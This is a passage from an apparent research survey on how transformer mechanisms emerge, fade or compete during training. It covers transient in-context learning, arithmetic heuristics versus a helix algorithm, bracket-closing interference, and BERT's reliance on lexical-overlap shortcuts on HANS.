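Accuracy on the test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

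They describe this shift from copying to recall as the reverse of grokking, since copying works with new labels and recall does not. The later mechanism is "better" only at fitting the training data. Gibson and colleagues' transformers also sometimes shifted from generalising to memorising.

Wider networks kept the ability for longer, as did networks that had to learn more characters, but deeper networks did not reliably do so. Moderate weight decay, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than recall. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay should favour the solution that needs smaller weights.

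Singh and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that the two mechanisms compete. Wider networks keep the copying ability longer, which could be because more room in the residual stream reduces competition. To test whether extra width simply makes copying easier to learn, the team trained networks on data that allowed only one of the mechanisms. Extra width consistently improved recall but not copying, so easier copying probably doesn't explain the effect. The decline in copying also slowed when they applied weight decay to the MLP layers or the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. These experiments show that changing the network or its training changes how long copying lasts, but they don't identify which components compete.

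Learned mechanisms also fade in related settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) examines how a generalising solution to regression problems emerges and then fades. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that one form of in-context learning can fade while another persists. It also reports that "active forgetting", which repeatedly erases some of what the network has learned, preserves the form that can otherwise fade.

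Large language models may behave differently. Text contains many rare words, and Singh and colleagues found that a moderately skewed mix of common and rare characters delays the decline. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector scores were still rising at the end of training in the Pythia models they studied.

### A later strategy that reuses half the circuit

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third for the model to label, drawn from 12,800 classes of characters.

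The strategy that took over used the context as well as recall. The network chose between the two labels in the sequence by recalling which one it had seen with that character during training. If neither label was right, it did little better than chance. The paper calls this context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall.

Swapping labels shows which strategy determines the network's answer. Suppose that character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25. The researchers show X with 25 and Y with 24, then ask for the label of another X. Copying gives 25 and constrained recall gives 24. The network gave the copying answer early in training and the constrained recall answer later. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

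Copying uses the two-head circuit that Olsson and colleagues described, with previous-token heads in layer 1 and induction heads in layer 2. As the model changed to constrained recall, the layer 1 heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The layer 2 heads kept copying a label to the output.

To confirm that the change happened in layer 1, Singh and colleagues built hybrid networks from two checkpoints of the same run:

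- They took layer 2 and the output weights from the end of training and everything else from an earlier checkpoint. After the first phase of training, the hybrid behaved like the earlier checkpoint, even when that checkpoint was still copying from context.
- They fixed the embedding and layer 1 at one checkpoint and let layer 2 come from later ones. Behaviour hardly changed from then on.

This is strong causal evidence, although only for a very small network. The induction heads remained, but as part of a different strategy, so a researcher who found them in the finished network could easily conclude that it still learned from context.

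The finished network also relied heavily on layer 1. On a test of constrained recall where chance was 50%, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% without layer 1's contribution to the keys in layer 2, and to 59.3% without its contribution to the values, the information that the heads copy. But a network with a single layer can also learn constrained recall, so the large effect of ablation shows how this network carries out the strategy, not that the strategy requires those components.

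Constrained recall also helped copying form. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, a new network got stuck and learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it fixed layer 2 and output weights from the finished network.

Those weights had already been through a copying phase, which might explain why they helped. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that allowed constrained recall but not copying, and repeated the experiment with its weights. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed copying to develop, while earlier and later ones did not. When they switched this network to the ordinary data, copying appeared briefly if they switched early and not at all if they switched late. So a partly formed version of constrained recall supplies components that copying can use, but a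 fully formed version keeps copying from developing. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

They summarise it in a small mathematical model with four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts to minimise

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are fixed targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Copying and constrained recall both need b and c, which stand for layer 2, but copying also needs a while constrained recall needs d. The last term penalises having both a and d, which mirrors the inability of layer 1 heads to fully attend to two positions at once. The vector d takes longer to learn because it has 160 entries and a has 20. When μ is positive, perfect copying still leaves the first factor at μ, and only constrained recall can bring the product to zero. In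 simulations, the network learns the vector a first, then a shrinks back towards zero as d grows.

If μ is zero, the faster strategy should last. In the real network, copying probably has a disadvantage because it must match two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label, and copying persisted. With the same change, copying also showed no sign of decline in the larger 12-layer set-up from 2023, although it declines slowly there even without the change.

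Researchers could test whether BERT's early layers, which include L4H0, already do what the later rule requires before HANS accuracy rises. They would take those layers from a checkpoint before the rise and combine them with the later layers of the fully trained model. If this hybrid handled swapped subjects and objects, the answer would be yes. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the two sets of layers might no longer be compatible.

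### Abilities that collapse in a small language model

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar looked for abilities that fade in a language model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Their "probes" are tests of the model's behaviour, unlike the classifiers described earlier. Most of the word associations they tested emerged reproducibly across five random seeds and seemed to last. But on three of the eight tests of sentence structure, the model's performance peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed.

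| Test | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar used activation patching to locate the first of these collapses, comparing the peak and final checkpoints of two further runs. The effect was concentrated in the first three layers. It was 38.3 percentage points in one run and 23.3 in the other, but the second figure is only 1.83 standard errors from zero. Ablation identified a different critical head in each run, both in the first layer.

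Removing some of those heads had opposite effects on different tests, which suggests that training had given them a new function that interfered with the old one. If they had just deteriorated, removing them should have had similar effects on each test. Another head had only weakened, and removing it brought no benefit. These ablations are causal evidence about which heads matter at a checkpoint, but they don't show what in training caused the change. The new function also may not belong to a better mechanism for the same task, since performance on that task got worse. Li and Sreedhar present their explanation as a hypothesis from one small model.

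### Heads that matter by one measure only

Whether a head seems to fade can also depend on how researchers measure its effect. *Ghost Heads Across Training* follows OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and a stage of reinforcement learning called RL-Zero. On arithmetic and mathematics problems, the model could get the right answer at least once in 32 attempts long before it could reliably get it on the first attempt.

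The study uses two versions of activation patching: greedy, which measures changes in the model's top answer, and distributional, which measures changes in the probabilities of all its answers. Ghost heads have a large effect on the first measure and almost none on the second. For example, if a wrong answer has a probability of 0.31 and the right one 0.30, a head that raises the right answer to 0.32 changes the top answer but barely changes the probabilities.

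Ghost heads were most prominent when the training objective changed, and they declined within each phase. During mid-training, the effects became concentrated in a few heads that mattered on both measures. This concentration took 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining (*Olmo 3*, 2025). RL-Zero also changes the objective, but it did not bring the ghost heads back. It improved first attempts through small changes spread across the model. The same disagreement between measures appeared in three model families.

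Although the patching is causal, a ghost head's decline is weak evidence that the model has dropped an early mechanism, because the head may never have done much beyond deciding between two nearly equal answers. Patching results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares replacing some of the prompt's tokens with adding random noise, on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The two methods identified mostly different heads. To show that a head's effect has declined between two checkpoints, researchers therefore need to use the same corruption at both and check that the decline appears on more than one measure.

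## Can a collection of heuristics do the work of a general algorithm?

A large enough collection of heuristics can give the right answer over a limited range of inputs, and some language models seem to do arithmetic this way. Thousands of neurons each apply a weak rule, such as "the answer ends in 8", and together they favour the right answer. Researchers tracked such rules through the training of one model, Pythia-6.9B, and did not see an algorithm replace them. But a study of nearly the same models describes their addition as a single compact algorithm, and experiments so far haven't settled which description is better.

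### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. The prompts were problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. Each number is a single token in these models, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step instead of digit by digit.

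Using activation patching, the researchers replaced a single component's activation on 226 − 68 with its activation on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38. In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. One copies the first number to the final position, another copies the operator and another copies the second number. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then compute the answer, which a probe could read only at the final position from layer 16 onwards.

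They checked this circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

where the score is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. The average was 0.96. This figure covers only problems that the full model gets right.

Within each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum

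h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

where hₙ is the activation of neuron n on the current input and vₙ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. For subtraction, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is most active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the two numbers and passes information to later layers.

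These heuristics only narrow the possible answers, whereas the word-overlap shortcut gives a complete one. For example, the heuristic "the result is between 150 and 180" is true whenever its neuron responds to the right problems.

### How weak rules pick out one number

For 226 − 68, suppose that three neurons each add one point to every number that fits their rule:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Middle digit is 5 | Total |
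|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate this problem with neurons for the range and the final digit. They also report rules similar to the middle-digit rule. The equal points are a simplification. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, 31 fit the range, 100 end in 8 and 100 have a middle digit of 5, but only 158 fits all three rules.

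Each rule already involves some arithmetic. To detect that the result of 226 − 68 ends in 8, a neuron has to combine the final digits of the two numbers, although it can ignore the rest.

The researchers sorted neurons into types by comparing the k problems that fit a rule with the k problems on which a neuron is most active. For direct heuristics, the ranking of the neuron's top problems also depends on how much it raises the right answer. A neuron counts as an example of the rule if the two sets overlap by at least 60%. For instance, 5,146 addition problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron matches that rule if at least 3,088 of them are among its own top 5,146. The types include ranges, remainders, digit patterns and problems whose two numbers are identical. A neuron can belong to several types, and some important neurons fit none.

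### What removing the rules does

If the neurons work as these labels suggest, removing one type should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that fit its rule. On average, accuracy on those problems fell by 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their rule and partly because other types of heuristic still favour the right answer.

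Nikankin and colleagues therefore also removed neurons from all the types that apply to a given problem. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The damage probably doesn't come from general disruption either, because *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

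Llama3-8B makes mistakes, scoring 97% on addition and 84% on multiplication. Missing heuristics don't seem to be the reason, because in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong. In total, though, the neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score on those problems than on the ones the model got right.

### Does an algorithm replace the heuristics during training?

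Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint where they judged its arithmetic to be good, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons that apply heuristics in the finished model took on those roles gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that had already taken on their final roles supplied an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Other heuristic neurons supplied the rest but became vestigial later in training.

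*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* also repeated the ablations at every checkpoint. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer always reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the project page, the researchers conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

This is fairly good evidence that Pythia did not switch to a mechanism that bypasses these neurons. It is weaker evidence about what came first, because step 23,000 is already 16% of the way through training. Pythia also never became good at arithmetic. At the end of training it scored 30% on addition, 27% on multiplication, 4% on subtraction and 75% on division, though half of the division problems have the answer 0. A model that adds almost perfectly, such as Llama3-8B, could have developed differently, and nobody has repeated the analysis on its checkpoints.

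### When unreliable components outweigh reliable ones

A collection of components can also fail when some of them favour wrong answers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b, Pythia-6.9b and four sizes of GPT-2). The models had to close the brackets in a line of code such as "print(str(str(456", which needs ")))". Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly on three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

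Rai and colleagues tested each attention head and MLP neuron on its own by applying the logit lens to its output. They counted the output as correct if the correct token scored at least as high as the other three. The table shows how many heads reached 70% accuracy, grouped by the number of bracket lengths, out of four, on which they reached it.

| Model | All heads | One length | Two | Three | Four |
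|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

A head that always favours "))" is right whenever the line needs two brackets, so only success on several lengths shows that a head responds to the input. The researchers therefore call a component's mechanism "sound" if it reaches 70% accuracy on at least two lengths, and "faulty" if it is less reliable. One head in CodeLlama, L30H0, was right almost every time on all four lengths, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. It can do this only because earlier layers have already processed the line, so it is just the last step of a sound mechanism.

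They also measured each component's recall (how often it promotes a token when that token is right) and precision (how often a token is right when the component promotes it). A component counted as promoting a token if the token's score was at least half the highest score the component gave any token. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. For example, most components that help with ")))" also help with "))))", and the model's answer depends on small differences in the tokens' total scores.

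If the reliable components are present but too weak, strengthening them should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many bracket lengths they handled, and then by a score combining precision and recall. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same for every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four brackets for reasons the researchers could not identify.

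Strengthening 20 heads did not reduce general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama and Pythia changed by about one problem each, and Llama2 improved from 11.6% to 17.1%. Strengthening 30 heads also helped with arithmetic. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 74.1% to 80.1%.

These results support the claim that useful information was already in the networks, as it was in Kumon and Yanaka's translation models. They are weaker evidence that faulty components cause the errors, because the experiment strengthened reliable heads but did not remove unreliable ones. The test is also narrow, because all the prompts for a given number of brackets are identical except for a three-digit number. A head could therefore get all four lengths right by telling four templates apart, without any general way of tracking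 open brackets. Rai and colleagues accept that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit of their method.

### Are networks made of heuristics throughout?

Some interpretability researchers propose that neural networks work entirely through heuristics. In their view, every layer applies many simple rules learned from the training data, later layers apply further rules to the results, and combining enough of these rules produces apparently general abilities. Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work on a transformer that predicts legal moves in a board game, apparently using many separate heuristics. They think heuristics could be enough for a board game, but that no single heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic.

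The hypothesis is hard to test unless it limits the number of rules or how they combine, because simple rules can together carry out an exact algorithm. For example, a calculator adds exactly even though each of its logic gates follows a simple rule. A testable version might be that each heuristic depends on only a few others, or that it passes on very little information. The evidence for the hypothesis is also likely to be biased, because researchers can find simple rules more easily than complicated structures.

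If "heuristic" means a rule that covers only part of a task, some networks clearly learn more than a collection of heuristics. Examples are the small networks that do modular addition by rotation, and He, Jenne and colleagues' network for shortest distances, which worked on much larger graphs than those it was trained on. These networks show that training can produce an algorithm, but each learned only one or two tasks, so they don't show that a language model has learned such an algorithm.

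### Addition as one compact algorithm

The most direct reply comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on addition with numbers from 0 to 99, and concluded that all three use a version of the rotation algorithm. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a linear function of nine quantities:

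a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This is a generalised helix, which keeps turning as *a* increases. To add 27 and 48, the model adds their angles. For T = 10, the angles are 7/10 and 8/10 of a turn, which add up to one and a half turns, so the answer ends in 5. For T = 100, the angles are 27/100 and 48/100 of a turn, which add up to 75/100, so the answer is near 75.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the model's real activation for the number a with their nine-term approximation. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads bring the two numbers together, then MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and finally layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

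This is good evidence that the models use a shared, periodic representation of numbers, but weaker evidence for the addition step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They also acknowledge that the algorithm may be one of several methods the models use together. The helix for a + b explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B. For three other tasks, including integer division, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses than a general-purpose approximation did.

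The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation follows cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10). Its highest activations all occur when the sum ends in 8, so the sorting procedure in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would label it an "ends in 8" heuristic with complete overlap. Removing it would reduce accuracy most on sums that end in 8, as expected of a heuristic. But the neuron could equally well be responding to one angle of a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter, but argue that the mechanism also includes many other kinds of rule.

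### What evidence would tell them apart?

Accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show whether a model is using an algorithm or a set of heuristics that covers all those inputs. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and a finite set of rules could get every one right. The number of neurons involved isn't much better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues studied about 3,200 neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 in GPT-J to complete 80% of the problems, yet they call the mechanism an algorithm.

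Larger inputs provide a better test, because an algorithm has a short description that applies to inputs of every size, whereas a collection of local rules needs new rules as the range grows. This is hard to check in the models in these studies, which have a separate token for each number only up to a limit of between about 360 and 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might give different results. Researchers could train such a model to add numbers of up to five digits, then test it on ten-digit numbers.

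A model can represent its inputs clearly and still fail this test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, did not learn a procedure that extended addition beyond the training range. At the position where the model gives its answer, linear probes could recover the final digits of the two numbers with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the final digit of the sum with only 12.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. So the model had the periodic information about the inputs but had not combined it in a form that a linear probe could read.

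Researchers could also change an intermediate value and see whether everything that should depend on it changes too. If they rotated the representation of 27 to the position for 32 on the helix, a model that adds by rotation should raise its answer by 5 whatever the second number is. If the model uses a collection of separate rules, some neurons might respond to the change while others still promoted the old answer. The test would be stronger if they fitted the helix without using 32 or the numbers near it. Kantamneni and Tegmark took a step towards this when they found that numbers left out of the fit fell in the expected places on the helix.

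Even a successful intervention might not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms can match a single network's responses to interventions. Sun and Toneva (2026) add in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Their method tests whether two models share an interpretation, even if nobody has specified what that interpretation is. In principle, researchers could use this method to compare a language model with a small network known to add by rotation.

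### When is a component "non-generalising"?

A component can be useful on only some inputs without failing to generalise. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 does no harm if it is inactive on other inputs. A head that always favours "))" is also useful on some inputs, but it pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the rest. The word-overlap shortcut is like this head, because it still favours "entailment" where that is wrong.

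Whether a component helps also depends on the components around it. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes both ")))" and "))))", so it can't distinguish between them, but it still helps the model if another component can. Some of BERT's word-matching heads are probably useful to both the shortcut and the later rule. Calling these heads non-generalising would confuse what they compute with how a particular subnetwork uses it.

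Rai and colleagues' method could help explain why BERT still gets most pairs with an "if" clause wrong. Either BERT has no components that reliably recognise these pairs, or it has them but other components outweigh them. Researchers could look for heads that favour "non-entailment" after "if" but "entailment" after "since", strengthen them, and test the model on new sentence templates. If accuracy rose on both kinds of sentence, BERT would already have contained a sound mechanism that was too weak to determine its answer.

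## What decides whether a model moves beyond the heuristic?

Whether a network moves beyond a shortcut depends on its training data, how long it trains and partly on chance. BERT models fine-tuned on the same data can have the same MNLI accuracy but correctly classify anywhere from none to two-thirds of the examples in which subject and object are swapped. A few hundred training examples that contradict the shortcut can make a large difference, and so can sentences that don't contradict it. Researchers have found ways to make useful attention heads form sooner, but they have mostly measured how well the resulting models predict text, not whether they rely less on shortcuts.

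### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI for three passes through the data. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Their MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93% of MNLI examples on average. Their HANS accuracy varied much more. The table covers sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails.

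| Kind of pair | Lowest | Average | Highest | Bhaskar and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% | 86.7% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 73.5% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 14% | 41% | 70% | 33.0% |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 2% | 17% | 42% | 33.4% |

Bhaskar and colleagues trained their model for five passes over the data. It scored well above the best of the 100 runs on swapped pairs, so a lucky seed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But it scored below the average of those runs on "if" clauses, which suggests that a model can improve on one kind of sentence without improving on the others.

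The BERT subnetworks for MNLI all came from one fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether the heuristic core also varies between models. McCoy, Min and Linzen published the weights of their 100 models, so researchers could prune the best and the worst and check whether both contain the same nine heads.

### Models with different strategies lie in different basins

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well, so small differences between runs can decide which set a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea using the same 100 models. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, mixed the weights,

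θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measured the mixed network's loss on new MNLI examples as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

The five models with the highest accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs were well connected to one another, and so were the five with the lowest, but the loss rose between the two groups. So the models that followed the overlap shortcut and those that often avoided it lay in different basins, even though their MNLI accuracy was similar.

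To compare all the models, the researchers needed a single number for each pair. The usual one is the highest value along the path of

loss of the mixed network − (α · loss of A + (1 − α) · loss of B)

This can miss a barrier in the middle. If the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.50, the formula gives zero, although the loss rises by 0.10 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the path, which is 0.10 here.

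They used the convexity gap to divide the models into two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs much better than its sharpness did. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a model's weights, and researchers have often linked it to poor generalisation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a similar result from stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another.

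The larger cluster, which did better on lexical overlap, also relied on shortcuts. Models that did well on pairs designed to expose the constituent shortcut, such as pairs with "if" clauses, tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use heuristics based on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. A model that moves beyond one heuristic may therefore be adopting another.

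The clusters show where runs end up, but not why a particular run ends up in one or the other. They suggest that some runs get stuck in the heuristic cluster. Among BERT models fine-tuned on QQP, those near its edge drifted towards the generalising cluster later in training, while those near its centre moved further in.

### The few examples that contradict the shortcut

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

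They link this late rise to a small part of the training data. MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. (The HANS paper counted only 261, presumably because it matched words differently.) BERT learned such pairs slowly. Its training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Its accuracy on new pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth pass, about when HANS accuracy did.

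To test whether these pairs cause the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance, whereas removing the same number of random pairs had little effect. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so pairs that only partly contradict the shortcut probably matter too.

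A second experiment better isolates the effect of the counterexamples. When the researchers trained BERT on QQP together with three inference datasets, its accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed from QQP's 364,000 training pairs the 228 non-paraphrase pairs whose two sentences used identical words, and accuracy fell to 38.2%. When they removed 228 random pairs instead, it was 44.3%. So most of the benefit of the extra datasets seems to come from helping BERT learn more from those 228 counterexamples. Even 45.9% is poor, since always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

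Pretraining seems to help in a similar way. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS as a whole. BERT trained from random weights scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT 62.5%, and the larger version of RoBERTa 77.1%. Pretrained models lost most of this advantage without the high-overlap counterexamples, so Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few counterexamples but doesn't enable it to handle patterns missing from its training data. This would make sense if pretraining supplies heads that compare words and the counterexamples teach the model how to use them.

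The kind of counterexample also matters. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the lexical-overlap shortcut, and BERT improved most on that part of HANS. On the subsequence part it scored 52.7%, barely above chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen stopped training after three passes through the data, when HANS accuracy is usually still rising, so some of their 100 models may have been slow to move beyond the heuristic rather than stuck on it. But longer training doesn't seem to make runs much more alike. The 100 models averaged 28% on lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Tu and colleagues' five longer BERT runs averaged about 56%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, if we assume that they got 96% right where the shortcut works, as the 100 models did.

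### Sentences that favour a rule without contradicting the shortcut

Some examples in MNLI directly contradict the shortcut. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) shows that training data can favour a better rule even when no example contradicts the shortcut.

In this experiment, small transformers were trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The two rules give the same answer on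 every training question and different answers on every out-of-distribution (OOD) question. A model that always follows the linear rule scores 0% on the OOD test, and one that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

The training data can also include statements that the model only has to repeat. Some are centre-embedded, meaning one clause interrupts another, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Others are right-branching, with the extra clause at the end. Repeating a sentence doesn't involve moving a verb, so neither kind contradicts the linear rule.

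In a second task, the models changed sentences from past to present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra" and gives "smiles", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "peacocks", and gives "smile".

Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each mixture for 300,000 steps, changing only the seed. ID accuracy was perfect in every case.

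| Task | Other sentences or mixture | OOD result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | No repeated statements | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| Questions | Right-branching statements only | No run learned the hierarchical rule |
| Questions | Centre-embedded statements only | Runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule |
| Tense | 5% centre-embedded | Most runs did worse than chance on right-branching sentences and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones |
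| Tense | Up to 50% centre-embedded | Most runs succeeded on both kinds as the share rose |

They argue that centre-embedded sentences make it useful to track which verb belongs to which noun. In a right-branching sentence, nearby words are usually enough to predict the verb. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the noun from its verb, so a model predicts the verb better if it represents the sentence's structure. It can then use that representation to form questions.

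This differs from Tu and colleagues' result, in which extra datasets helped little without direct counterexamples. One reason may be that the linear and hierarchical rules fit the training questions equally well, so a small advantage from another task can decide between them. Qin and colleagues also used artificial sentences with a 72-word vocabulary, where repeating a statement requires the same structure as forming a question.

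Mixing the two kinds of statement made training less predictable. The researchers measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation:

TV = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|

Total variation is the size of the change between checkpoints, averaged over the run. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 points over 150 checkpoints, while a run that swings by 20 points at every checkpoint has one of 20. In all five mixtures tested for questions, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. When about 10% of the examples were right-branching, some stable runs learned the linear rule and others the hierarchical one, depending on the seed. Other runs kept oscillating, even though their training loss and in-distribution accuracy were stable.

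The variety of sentence structures in the training data had a separate effect. Models trained on few distinct structures memorised patterns for each one and followed neither rule consistently. Models trained on many settled on a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences determined which one. Intermediate variety again gave unstable results. More varied data therefore encourages a model to learn a rule, but that rule may still be the shortcut.

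### Training length and depth

A network may take a long time to learn the hierarchical rule even when the data favour it. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with two to ten layers on the same two tasks, using ten seeds for each depth. When ID accuracy levelled off, average OOD accuracy at the best depth was below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. After 300,000 steps, it was nearly 90% on questions and nearly 80% on tense. They call this structural grokking and also saw it on nested brackets.

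Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers can't learn the hierarchical rule from this data. Murty and colleagues attribute those failures partly to early stopping, the common practice of ending training when in-distribution accuracy stops improving. Early stopping would also make BERT's late improvement on HANS easy to miss.

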